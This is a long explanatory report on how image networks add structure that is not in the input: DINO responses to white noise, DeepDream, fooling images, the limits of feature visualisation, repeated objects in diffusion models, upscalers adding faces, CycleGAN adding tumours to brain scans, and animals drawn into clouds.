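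All six models date from 2025 or earlier and are small enough that the researchers ran them on a laptop. The largest has about seven billion weights. A search of research preprints found no pareidolia test of the large vision-language models of 2026, which may behave quite differently. None of the six learned purely without labels, since ViT-B/16 learned from labelled pictures and the others from pictures with text.

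### White noise in networks trained without labels

Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, tested the DINO family of networks, which learn from pictures alone. These networks divide a picture into small square patches and compute a list of numbers for each. Adjacent patches of white noise have nothing in common, because every pixel is independent of its neighbours, yet parts of the networks' responses to it formed regular patterns across the image. The patterns looked like smooth waves in DINOv3 and followed a grid in DINOv2. The original DINO showed only a weak gradient from top to bottom.

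To measure how much of this was the same every time, the researchers gave each network eight different noise images. They averaged the responses to four of them, did the same with the other four, and compared the two averages. If each response consists of a fixed pattern T and a part N that changes with the noise, their index is in effect

‖T‖² ÷ (‖T‖² + ‖N‖²)

An index of 1 means that the network responds identically to all noise, and 0 means that nothing recurs. The index was 0.22 for DINO, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3.

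The cause seems to be the training task. DINO learns to give matching descriptions of different crops of the same picture. A related network, iBOT, does this too, but also learns to predict the internal descriptions of hidden patches from the visible ones. Its index was 0.68. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also have a hidden-patch task. Lin and colleagues then trained two networks from scratch with the same pictures, design and random seed, but gave only one the hidden-patch task. That network developed a strong recurring pattern in its last layer within ten passes through the data, and the pattern in the other never became as strong. When they continued training an already trained iBOT network without the hidden-patch task, the pattern weakened.

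The researchers compare this with human pareidolia, in which expectations outweigh weak evidence. A network trained to predict hidden patches learns what patches usually contain, and its response to noise shows what it has learned. This is the best evidence so far that a particular kind of label-free training leads a network to add structure to an empty input, because the researchers changed only the task.

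It is weaker evidence about cats in clouds, because a pattern that barely changes from one noise image to the next can't be a response to accidental likenesses in the noise. The pattern is closer to Qwen2-VL's fixed answer for plain patches than to a person's impression of a face in a stain. The waves may also partly record each patch's position in the picture, which such a network needs in order to predict a hidden patch. This position information would also recur in every noise image.

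Lin and colleagues found that the recurring pattern in DINOv3's responses caused missed objects. They used a method that finds an object by grouping similar patches. With a mid-sized DINOv3 network, the method put its box in the right place in 42.5% of photographs, and in 68.1% when they scaled down the pattern. Adding DINOv3's pattern to DINO's responses made DINO fail in the same way, and so did adding a version with its positions shuffled. The damage therefore depended on how much of the response the pattern took up, not on its shape.

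### What carries over to training without labels

Of these experiments, only the noise test on the DINO family bears directly on training without labels. It shows that the hidden-patch task encourages structure that the input lacks. Its main comparisons leave out networks trained with labels, so they can't show whether labels would have prevented the effect. The test also didn't check whether any unit responded to faces or animals, or whether common subjects in the training pictures produced more false structure than rare ones.

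The two mathematical models apply in part to networks trained without labels, because they describe any detector that compares an image with a template or a list of parts, however it learned them. A unit like the one in the 2012 network differs slightly from the template model because it adds up the evidence for its pattern and has no direct penalty for extra detail. But contrast normalisation would remove broad gradations, and when fine detail is strong, it would also weaken the part of the image that matches the unit's pattern. Such a unit should therefore also respond most to textures with structure at about the scale of its pattern, though nobody seems to have measured this.

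The effects of animal faces, training tasks and question wording all involved labels or text, so there is no good reason to expect the same numbers without them. The shuffled and plain-colour controls are more useful than the rates. Faces in Things and the trained DINO networks are public, so a researcher could pick a unit or direction that responds to real faces, set a threshold on photographs of people, and then compare its responses to the face-like regions and the three controls. The controls would be essential with DINOv3, because a response that also appeared on white noise could not be attributed to the objects in the pictures.

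## DeepDream: turning a faint response into a picture

The famous pictures of animals in clouds date from June 2015, when three Google engineers described a way to alter a photograph so that a trained network responds to it more strongly. The method, which became known as DeepDream, can turn a cloud into a detailed bird. These pictures are weaker evidence of false detection than they look, because the network had learned from labelled pictures and the bird appears only after many rounds of changes to the photograph.

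### Changing the picture instead of the network

Activation maximisation, the technique used to compute the cat's face of 2012, changes the picture while keeping the network's weights fixed. The program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen unit's activation, changes the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) begins with an example in which random noise is changed step by step into something the network classifies as a banana.

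In DeepDream, a person supplies a photograph and chooses only a layer. The program then strengthens whatever that layer already responds to in the photograph. Low layers tend to add strokes and simple decorative patterns, while high layers add parts of objects or whole objects.

If a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations in the layer, a simple score for the program to increase is

½ × (a₁² + a₂² + …)

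Each step then changes the picture x by the rule

new x = x + η × (a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …)

Here g₁ is the gradient of the first unit's activation, a list of how much increasing each pixel would raise that activation, and η sets the size of the step. The rule multiplies each unit's gradient by its activation, so the units that respond most strongly change the picture most, and a unit with zero activation doesn't change it.

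In the earlier single-unit example, a cloud had a match of 0.3 with the cat direction and an activation of 0.25. The gradient of that unit is the cat direction, so each step adds a little of the cat pattern to the cloud. When η is 0.2, each step multiplies the activation by 1.2.

| Steps | Activation of the cat unit | Cat pattern added to the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
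| 2 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 0.82 |

After four steps, the activation passes 0.5, a threshold that the original cloud did not reach. After eight, it is higher than the 0.95 that a perfect cat produces. The cloud is still in the picture, but the cat pattern on top of it is now nearly as strong.

Units that start at zero can become active later. Suppose a dog unit's direction has a match of 0.5 with the cat direction, because both include two eyes above a nose. The cloud's match with the dog direction is only 0.02, and the dog unit needs more than 0.05 to respond, so it starts at zero. Two steps add 0.11 of the cat pattern, which raises the dog match to 0.075 and activates the unit. From then on, the program also draws a dog. A dog in the finished picture therefore doesn't prove that the dog unit responded to the original cloud.

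### Why neighbouring pixels should be correlated

Mordvintsev and colleagues report that turning noise into a picture of a banana does not work very well unless they also require the picture to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels.

Many different images can strongly activate the same unit, and most of them look like nothing in particular. Suppose a unit's direction is 0.6 of a broad cat outline plus 0.8 of a fine speckle. Photographs contain hardly any of this speckle, so in practice the unit responds to the outline, and training does little to remove the speckle from its weights. But activation maximisation follows the whole direction and adds more speckle than outline. If the program smooths away the speckle after every step, the outline appears, but the activation grows only 36% (0.6 squared) as fast.

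The constraint therefore makes the result easier to recognise, but people chose it using their knowledge of what photographs look like. Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024), in *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*, describe a version with a stronger constraint, which searches only among pictures that a separate image generator can produce. Its results look much more realistic, although it maximises the same unit. The added realism comes from the generator, so it is little evidence about the unit.

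### Birds in the clouds

The post's cloud example starts with a photograph of white clouds in a blue sky. Mordvintsev and colleagues explain that if a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it look more like one. The network then responds more strongly on the next pass, and the process repeats until a detailed bird appears. Close-ups of the result show mixtures, which they named "Admiral Dog", "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish".

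The objects that appeared depended on the photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The program was therefore building on shapes already in the photograph, rather than simply inserting the same animal every time, as the white-noise pattern in DINOv3 might suggest.

The engineers say the animals appear because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals. Missing labels don't explain them, since the post describes adjusting the network until it gives the desired classifications, which requires labels.

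### Why so many dogs

Dogs make up 12% of the pictures in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition in image classification, according to *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020). From 2012, the organisers included many dog breeds to test fine distinctions as well as coarse ones. Rhizome, an arts organisation, says that Google's network was trained on the 2012 pictures and that one task that year was to tell 120 kinds of dog apart.

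*Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* attributes the dogs in the pictures to this frequency. It also notes that household objects seldom appear in DeepDream pictures, although the challenge has many categories of them. It suggests this is because a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common, while birds all have eyes and beaks. If so, DeepDream tends to produce visual patterns that recur often, as dogs' eyes and snouts do across more than a hundred categories. *Feature Visualization* catalogues the units in GoogLeNet, the network in Google's DeepDream code, and includes units for dog eyes, dog snouts, dogs on leashes and cat fur.

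The labels may also have contributed. A network needs many units for the details of dogs if it has to tell a miniature schnauzer from a hundred other breeds, but not if it is trained on the same pictures with the single label "dog". DeepDream pictures made with networks trained on places or cars contain other structures instead of dogs, but those networks had different labels as well as different pictures. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the pictures, someone could train three networks on the same pictures, one with breed labels, one with the single label "dog" and one without labels, and run DeepDream with each on the same images of clouds.

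ImageNet would not be a neutral choice for the label-free network, because a network can ignore the labels and still learn from the selection of pictures they produced. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) notes that ImageNet has well-balanced categories and many dog breeds because it was built for a classification contest.

### The same method without labels

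Caron and colleagues applied activation maximisation to a network trained without labels. Their method, DeepCluster, sorts pictures into groups according to the network's output, trains the network to predict the groups, and repeats. It samples the groups equally often, which reduces the influence of common kinds of picture on training.

The computed images showed larger textures in deeper layers, though some units in the last convolutional layers seemed only to repeat textures from earlier ones. The researchers also looked for the photographs that activated each unit most. Some units responded to structures associated with particular kinds of object, and others to photographic style, such as a blurred background. *Neural Mixture Models with Expectation-Maximization for End-to-end Deep Clustering* (2021) also reports simple patterns in the first layer of a network trained without labels and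 complex patterns in the last.

It is hard to predict from this whether networks trained without labels would draw animals in clouds. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* found that label-free versions of AlexNet had many units for textures but relatively few for objects, so DeepDream would favour fur over whole dogs. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compared training with labels to a contrastive method and found that the two networks' intermediate layers were similar and only the last few differed sharply. Amplifying a middle layer might therefore produce similar pictures with either kind of training. But Grigg and colleagues used simple images, the AlexNet results are from 2017, and none of these studies amplified a photograph of a cloud.

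### What a drawn animal proves

The DeepDream clouds establish that repeated changes can draw an animal into a photograph that did not contain one.

The DeepDream pictures also suggest that the network responded to the clouds before anyone changed them, because the method needs some activation to build on. This is a modest finding, because almost any photograph activates something in a layer, and the original response may have been to a curve or patch of texture rather than to a bird.

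DeepDream pictures do not show that the network would have detected a bird in the original photograph. In the numerical example, the cat unit stayed below the threshold of 0.5 until the fourth step, and by then the picture had changed. Checking this only requires giving the network the original photograph and reading its output, which is much easier than making a DeepDream picture. Mordvintsev and colleagues do not report doing this.

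### Confident answers to meaningless patterns

A classifier can confidently label an object in a picture where nobody would recognise it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for such pictures. The algorithm starts with random images, changes them at random, and keeps the image that receives the highest confidence for each category. The researchers tested AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and a smaller network trained on handwritten digits.

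With the digit network, the algorithm quickly found meaningless images that scored 99.99%. It was less successful with AlexNet when the pixels varied independently. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was about 22%, though 45 categories had an image that scored at least 99%. When the researchers switched to a method that favours symmetry and repetition, the median rose to 88% after 5,000 rounds. Activation maximisation also produced mostly unrecognisable images that scored 99.99%.

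The patterned images often contained features typical of the category. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the researchers removed some of the repeated parts, confidence often fell slightly. The classifier therefore seems to have added up local evidence even when the parts didn't form a plausible object, much as the 2012 cat unit would.

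Unlike the DeepDream clouds, these results show that a network can detect an object that is not there. But the researchers searched through thousands of images to find the ones that caused this error. The poor results with independent pixels suggest that random noise seldom produces a confident classification from AlexNet, and the experiment did not measure how often an ordinary cloud would. The network also had no "none of these" option, as in the test where networks produced the labels "knife" or "clock".

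The researchers put 9,000 fooling images into a new category, retrained the ImageNet network and ran the search again. The network's median confidence in the resulting images fell from 88% to 12%. The digit network, however, still classified new fooling images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. Labelled examples of non-cats can therefore help, but not always.

Even the successful case may not carry over to clouds. The retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same drawing method into the new category, so it had apparently learned, at least in part, to recognise the drawing method rather than the absence of an object.

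Dogs and cats were among the hardest categories to fake, although DeepDream draws dogs readily. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network recognised them better because it was trained on more pictures of them. Alternatively, the many similar categories may have made high scores harder to reach, since an image has to look like one breed and not like similar ones. DeepDream avoids this problem because its dogs can be a mixture of breeds.

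### How far to trust the pictures

Researchers use activation maximisation, often called feature visualisation, to find out what a unit detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) challenged this use in three ways.

They began by building networks that produce misleading pictures. In one, they added a small classifier that told photographs from computed images with 99.5% accuracy. A unit connected to it responded to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produced a picture of a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

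Nobody had tampered with the DeepDream network, so the same paper's test of an ordinary network is more relevant. The test used Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, and compared each layer's activations for computed images with those for photographs of the same category. A score of 1 means the activations are as similar as those for two photographs of the same category, and 0 means they are as similar as those for photographs of different categories. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A computed image of a cat may therefore activate the final "cat" unit while activating quite different units in earlier layers than a photograph of a cat does.

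The researchers also tested photographs of objects from outside ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar object produced more similar activations than a computed image and a photograph of its category did. The difference between computed images and photographs is therefore not fully explained by computed images being unlike anything in the training set. An amplified picture may be a poor guide to how the network processes an ordinary photograph, such as one of clouds.

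The third challenge is mathematical. Imagine a picture with two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two units with these activations:

unit A = 0.9 × first pixel + 0.1 × (1 − second pixel)

unit B = 0.1 × first pixel + 0.9 × (1 − second pixel)

Units A and B both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. Activation maximisation would therefore produce the same picture for both. But when both pixels are white, unit A gives 0.9 and unit B gives 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least cannot guarantee even a correct guess about whether its response to a new input will be closer to its maximum or its minimum.

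This proof concerns the worst case, and trained networks may behave better. In an experiment the same paper cites, volunteers looked at computed images for a unit and then chose which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did better than chance, though real photographs helped them more than computed images did. However, one of the two photographs had a very high activation and the other a very low one. A cloud that activates a cat unit weakly would be much harder to judge.

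Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to *Don't trust your eyes*, but supporters of the method, Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, had already defended it in 2017. They argued that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what accompanies it. They also wrote that visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and that people should combine it with other tools. In their catalogue of GoogLeNet units, they advise readers to check real pictures as well, because some units react to several unrelated things.

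*Inceptionism* describes using the method to compute pictures of dumbbells, which came with muscular arms attached. The paper suggests that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The pictures can't prove this, but they suggest testing the network on dumbbells without arms and arms without dumbbells. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using such pictures to explore ideas rather than confirm them. A DeepDream bird in the clouds is likewise a reason to measure how the bird units respond to unaltered clouds, but it cannot replace that measurement.

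### Imitating hallucinations

Suzuki and colleagues used these methods to imitate how human hallucinations look. People who take psychedelic drugs often describe images that grow out of something they are looking at, much as in pareidolia. The researchers imitated these with DeepDream's rule, which builds on the input picture. The complex hallucinations of Charles Bonnet syndrome, Parkinson's disease and Lewy body dementia usually appear spontaneously and look realistic. To imitate them, the researchers chose a target unit in advance, regardless of the input, and used the image generator to keep the result realistic.

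They then asked patients and people with recent psychedelic experience about the results, who rated the appropriate images as representative of what they had seen. This supports the claim that the method imitates the experience, but not that the two share a cause, and the researchers say they did not design the method to reproduce the mechanisms of disease. Reichert and colleagues, by contrast, did propose a mechanism with their label-free model of Charles Bonnet syndrome.

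## Image generators that add faces and animals to textures

DeepDream draws animals because a person tells the program to amplify whatever a network responds to. A diffusion model, now the usual kind of image generator, can add them without that instruction. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. At each step it estimates the picture underneath, although at the start there is none, and the estimate relies on what was common in the training pictures. This is harmless when the generator draws a picture from nothing, but the same tendency can put an astronaut in an empty sky, a face in a blurred window or feathers on a stone.

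### Estimating a clean picture from noise

Many current generators learn from mixtures of a real picture and random noise. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, give the recipe:

mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

When t is 1 the mixture is all noise, and when t is 0 it is the clean picture. The network receives the mixture and t, and predicts v, the noise minus the picture. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Most generators also receive a caption, but the task itself needs no labels. The prediction gives an estimate of the clean picture:

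estimated picture = mixture − t × v

Many pictures could have produced the same mixture of picture and noise, and the network minimizes its squared error by predicting their average, weighted by how probable each one is. A picture is more probable if it fits the noisy values well and if similar pictures were common in training.

Suppose that a region of an image can only be cat (+1) or cloud (−1), and that 90% of such regions in the training pictures were cats. The generator sees a noisy value of −0.2, slightly nearer to cloud. If the noise has standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives

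odds of a cat = 9 × e^(2 × (−0.2) ÷ σ²)

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of a cat | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 10% | −0.81 |

The noisy value and the training frequencies are the same in every row. When the noise is strong, −0.2 is weak evidence, so the answer depends mainly on how common cats are. With a standard deviation of 1, even a value of exactly −1, which is what a clean cloud would give, leaves the chance of a cat at 55%. Frequent cats lower the threshold here, unlike in the sparse autoencoder with one penalty for all its units. If cats and clouds were equally common, a cat would be the more likely answer only for values above zero. At 90% cats, that threshold drops to about −1.1 × σ².

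Each estimate also affects the next one. A standard deviation of 1 corresponds to t = 0.5, with picture and noise in equal parts, so the mixture is at −0.1. A step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 moves the mixture a fifth of the way towards the estimate of 0.72, to about 0.06. The picture now makes up 0.6 of the mixture, and dividing by that share gives a noisy value of 0.11 and a noise level of 0.67. The chance of a cat is then 94%, and one more step of the same size raises it to 99.8%, so the region will end as a cat even though it began on the cloud's side of zero. The generator produces the cat by working repeatedly on its own output, as the autoencoders did when they turned noise into their training photographs.

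### What a prompt adds

Generators that take a text prompt usually exaggerate its effect, with a technique called classifier-free guidance. The network makes two estimates at each step, with the prompt and without it, and the program combines them:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

If s is 1, this is simply the estimate with the prompt. The experiments on large images described below used 7.5.

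For example, suppose cats and clouds are equally common without a prompt, and the prompt raises the frequency of cats only to 60%. With a noisy value of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is −0.20 without the prompt and 0.00 with it, so the prompt alone makes a cat and a cloud equally likely. With s at 7.5, the guided estimate is 1.30, which is past the value of a perfect cat. Guidance makes pictures follow their prompts more closely, but it magnifies a weak effect of the prompt just as much in parts of the picture where no cat belongs.

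### An astronaut in every patch

SDXL, a widely used open generator, learned to make pictures 1,024 pixels square. A method called MultiDiffusion uses such a generator to make larger pictures without more training. It divides a large field of noise into overlapping patches of the usual size, removes noise from each patch separately and averages the overlaps. *DemoFusion* (Du, Chang and colleagues, 2023) explains why this fails for pictures of a particular object. Only the prompt constrains each patch, and the network has no information about the other patches. With the prompt "Astronaut on Mars during sunset", the network uses the same prompt for a patch of empty sky as for the patch where the astronaut is standing.

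The risk of an unwanted object grows with the number of patches, just as a detector's risk of a false detection grows with the number of places it searches in a photograph. With DemoFusion's default overlap of half a patch, a 2,048 × 2,048 pixel picture takes 9 patches and a 4,096 × 4,096 pixel picture takes 49. If each patch had an independent 5% chance of producing an unwanted astronaut, 37% of the smaller pictures and 92% of the larger ones would contain at least one.

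DemoFusion gives the patches a shared layout. It first makes a small picture, enlarges it and adds noise. It then removes the noise patch by patch, blending in the layout of the enlarged picture during the early steps. Du and colleagues note that too much noise erases the layout, while too little leaves the defects of the enlargement in place. The same trade-off appears in the toy case, where the training frequencies dominate at a noise level of 1 and the evidence dominates at 0.3.

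The shared layout removed the large duplicates but left small ones in the background. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AccDiffusion*, looked for the cause by removing parts of DemoFusion. Removing the prompt eliminated the small duplicate astronauts along with much of the fine detail, while removing the shared layout brought back the large ones. They conclude that the prompt pushes every patch towards drawing the object, the layout counteracts this, and the small copies result from these opposing effects.

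Their remedy gives each patch its own version of the prompt. While the generator makes the small picture, the program records which areas respond to each word. A word stays in a patch's prompt only if the area responding to it covers more than a set share of the patch, 30% by default. Choosing this threshold involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as in the detector. In their tests with "A cute corgi on the lawn", a low threshold could leave extra corgis in the image, and a high one could reduce detail.

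How often the copies appear is much less certain, because nobody in these studies counted them. Lin and colleagues point out that the standard scores for generated pictures do not reflect repetition well, and they rely on selected examples instead. In their results, repeated objects evidently do little to lower one standard score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. DemoFusion's largest pictures, in which they saw the most repetition, scored 33.21, slightly above the 33.07 of SDXL's ordinary pictures.

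### Repeats with a different cause

Newer generators such as Flux and Qwen-Image use transformers, which process a picture as a set of small blocks and need a signal to mark where each block is. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *UltraImage*, traced repeated content in these models to that signal. It consists of waves of different frequencies. A wave with frequency θ has the period

T = 2π ÷ θ

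so two blocks a distance T apart get the same value from it. The waves with short periods mainly affect texture. The one whose period is closest to the height of the training pictures governs the overall layout. In a picture taller than that period, the wave starts again, and the network treats two distant places as the same place.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing one wave at a time. Content repeated when the picture was taller than the period of the layout wave, and stopped repeating when they stretched the wave to cover the whole height. In Qwen-Image, a weaker repetition remained until they corrected more waves in the same way. The second astronaut in such a picture is a geometric error that can occur even if nothing in the noise resembles an astronaut, so repeated objects are not by themselves evidence of false detection.

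The patch problem also persists in Flux. When Li and colleagues used Flux to generate images 4,096 pixels square directly, the results had no recognisable content. They then limited each block's view of the image to a neighbourhood of the size used in training, but still gave it the whole prompt. This restored recognisable content but produced severe repetition. MultiDiffusion's patches also combine a narrow view with the full prompt, so the result fits Du and colleagues' explanation for SDXL.

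Starting from an enlarged small picture fixed the general layout, but some local repeats remained. Li and colleagues attribute these to the small picture influencing only the start of the process, after which the layout can drift. Their correction pulls the coarse structure of the estimated clean picture towards that of a smaller version at every step.

### Upscalers and the face in the window

An upscaler turns a small or blurred picture into a large, sharp one. Many different sharp pictures would shrink to the same small one. An older kind of upscaler, trained to minimise the pixel differences between its output and the original sharp picture, averages these possibilities and produces blur. In the toy case, it would return the estimate of 0.72, a faded cat with some cloud in it. A generative upscaler returns one of the possibilities, so it would draw a sharp cat 86% of the time and a sharp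 cloud the other 14%.

According to PetaPixel's *Gigapixel AI Accidentally Added Ryan Gosling’s Face to This Photo* (2020), the photographer Jomppe Vaarakallio enlarged a picture in 2020 with Topaz Labs' upscaler, Gigapixel AI, and found a face resembling Ryan Gosling's in a window. He ran the program again and got the same face. The face disappeared when he turned off the program's face detection.

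This is a single case, but the checkbox suggests that the program detected a face in the blur before drawing one. The added face therefore seems to have resulted from a false detection, which a DeepDream picture cannot show. The resemblance to Ryan Gosling is a viewer's judgement, not clear evidence of what the training pictures contained.

More recent upscalers can make similar errors. *Hallucination Score* (2025), from the University of Waterloo and Samsung's AI Center in Toronto, shows a diffusion-based upscaler called SeeSR adding feathers to a stone. SeeSR and similar programs steer the generator with features or tags extracted from the small picture. The paper warns that wrong tags may lead to false content and reports several instances, but it does not say whether a wrong tag caused the feathers.

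*Hallucination Score* defines content as false if it could not plausibly have been in the small picture, or to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as out of place compared with the true large picture. Invented blades of grass on a lawn are acceptable, but a changed face or unreadable lettering is not. A blurred enlargement may look poor but contain no false content, just as a detector that never responds makes no false detections.

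Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, use a stricter definition that covers any loss, change or unsupported addition. They shrank 90 photographs from 512 to 128 pixels square and restored them with six generative upscalers. They then had 200 people rate the 540 results against the originals, with about 20 ratings per result. The usual measures of picture quality and similarity correlated only weakly with these ratings (0.3 at most). PSNR, for example, gave the higher score to a version in which a building had become a rock formation.

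Their own measure has a vision-language model write questions and answers about the original and the enlargement, then checks how strongly each picture supports each answer. It subtracts the probability the model assigns to each answer without a picture. This precaution is sensible because Chen and colleagues found that an earlier model of the same family described a person even without an image. The measure reached correlations of 0.62 and 0.65.

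The ratings show that false content is common enough to study and that standard scores don't detect it. The ratings don't measure how often false faces or animals appear, because participants rated the overall severity of all kinds of change together.

### Zoom on phones

*Hallucination Score* warned that generative upscalers could not yet be trusted for zoom on phones, because damaged content would put users off more than blur does. Some manufacturers have used them anyway. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* describes a diffusion model that runs on the phone in a single step and processes pictures at up to 100 times magnification, with a distant deer as the example. Simons and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Samsung could follow Pixel’s Pro Zoom with new AI-powered Zoom enhancer*, say that Honor and vivo also use generative AI for long zoom. They found signs of a similar tool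 in unreleased code for Samsung's Gallery app, though the tool may never be released.

Android Authority reports that Google does not apply the Pixel's diffusion model to people. An illustration in another Android Authority article suggests why. It shows one algorithm enlarging the same face into eight slightly different-looking people. All eight may be plausible faces, but at most one can match the real person. The exclusion depends on recognising people, so it might not prevent the model from drawing a face where there was no person, though no test of this has been found.

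Most other evidence about phones is anecdotal:

- A PhoneArena reviewer photographed a fridge at 100 times magnification and got back a different handle. He did not name the phone, and his explanation, that it recognised a handle and drew a new one, is a guess.
- In a test retold in Dagens' *AI is quietly changing how you remember the world*, a user pointed a Samsung phone at a deliberately blurred picture of the Moon and got crisp craters. Samsung calls this a detail-enhancing function.
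- TechRadar's *iOS 27’s new Spatial Reframing tool puts ‘random dude’ into Redditor’s photo* concerns an Apple tool that changes the viewpoint of a picture.

The errors in these cases arise at different steps. If the software recognised the Moon, it was right, because the blurred picture did show the Moon, and it added only the craters. A tool that changes the viewpoint has to draw areas the camera never saw, so the stranger it added may not have come from a texture that looked like a person. Only the Gigapixel case has both something in the image that plausibly looked like a face and a test that removed the false face.

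### Tumours added and removed

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested whether content that is common in the training data is more likely to appear where it doesn't belong, which none of the cases so far shows. They changed how often tumours appeared in the training scans.

Their networks translated one type of MRI brain scan, called Flair, into another, called T1. One of the methods, CycleGAN, doesn't need matching pairs of scans. A generator turns Flair scans into T1 scans, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the results from real T1 scans. Training pushes the generator to produce scans that the discriminator classifies as real. A further network turns each result back into a Flair scan, and training also pushes the generator to make this scan match the original.

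The discriminator checks only whether a scan looks like the real T1 scans in the training set. If all the real scans contain tumours, a healthy brain is a clear sign of a fake, and the generator can fool the discriminator more often by adding a tumour. If half the Flair scans show tumours but 90% of the T1 scans do, the generator must add tumours to at least 80% of the healthy brains (40 of every 50) to match the T1 proportion exactly.

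The return trip does not always penalise a generator for adding a tumour to a scan of a healthy brain. According to *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, a generator can hide information about the original in its output. The return network can then use that information to restore the healthy brain, which it should not otherwise be able to recover from a scan with a tumour in it.

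Cohen and colleagues started with 1,700 synthetic brain scans, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They trained CycleGAN eleven times, varying the proportion of T1 scans with tumours from none to all while keeping the proportion of Flair scans with tumours at half. They also trained two methods that use matched pairs at the same eleven proportions, but for these the proportion had to change in both types of scan. This made 33 networks.

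The larger the share of tumour scans in CycleGAN's T1 training set, the more of its translated test scans were classified as showing a tumour. Networks trained only on healthy T1 scans removed tumours, and networks trained only on T1 scans with tumours added them. The paired method that also used a discriminator gave steadier classifications, but its pixel errors still changed with the mix of healthy and tumour scans in training. The least affected method had no discriminator and only minimised the difference between each pixel and the true one. It failed mainly when it was trained without tumours and had to translate a scan that contained one.

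These counts came from a small classifier rather than a doctor, and it was only 80% accurate, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Its errors are unlikely to explain the trend, because the same classifier was used on every network's output and the tumours are also visible in the published examples.

This is the most direct evidence that a network can add something to a picture because it was common in the training pictures. CycleGAN was also trained without labels. The researchers used their knowledge of the tumours to choose the mix, but gave CycleGAN only the two sets of scans.

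The mechanism is different from a cat unit responding to a cloud, though. Nothing suggests that the healthy brains had spots resembling tumours where the network drew them. The generator added tumours because the proportion of scans with tumours differed between the two sets. If the proportions had matched, it wouldn't have needed to add any, even if tumours were very common in both sets. But matching proportions still don't guarantee that each patient's scan keeps its own diagnosis.

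Cohen and colleagues advise against using such translations for diagnosis but do not object to using them as extra training pictures for other networks. The cancer-imaging review suggests adding a penalty for changes in areas where people have marked a tumour. That would bring labels back into the training and could protect only the features that someone had marked.

### Drawing the animals out of clouds

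The experiment closest to this report's title uses a diffusion model to add animals to clouds on purpose. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) wanted to predict which animals people see in a cloud. They collected 50 photographs of the sky and cut five clouds from each.

The researchers first gave the 250 unaltered clouds to two recognition systems: OneFormer, which was trained on labelled objects, and CLIP, which was trained on pictures with text. Neither found an animal in any of the clouds. If the clouds were independent samples, the rate of false detections would be below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. However, five clouds from the same sky are not fully independent, and CLIP's answers depend heavily on the texts it has to choose from, which the paper does not list. The result is still a direct measurement on clouds, and it goes against the popular idea that image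 networks readily find animals in them. It doesn't settle whether networks trained without labels do so, since neither system was trained that way.

The researchers then used a diffusion model to make each cloud look more like nine animals in turn. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once for a prompt such as "a horse" and once for "a cloud". The difference between the predictions, the same kind of difference that guidance multiplies, shows how to make the picture more horse-like. A mask kept the changes inside the cloud.

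OneFormer recognised the intended animal in 270 of the 2,250 results, or 12%. The researchers kept a result if the animal covered at least half of the cloud and the picture still resembled the original. To keep the change small, they blended each result with the untouched cloud and used the weakest blend that OneFormer recognised with a score above 0.8. Sixty results from 23 of the clouds passed. Most clouds did not become a convincing animal, even when one was explicitly requested. The method works by amplification, as DeepDream does, but it includes the check on the original picture that the DeepDream post lacked.

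To compare the predictions with human perception, the researchers collected 304 responses to individual clouds. People chose the animals they saw from a list of nine, watched a video in which the cloud changed into the predicted animal and back, and then chose again. Each response gives nine yes-or-no judgements.

| | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted animals that people saw | 49 of 456 | 138 of 456 |
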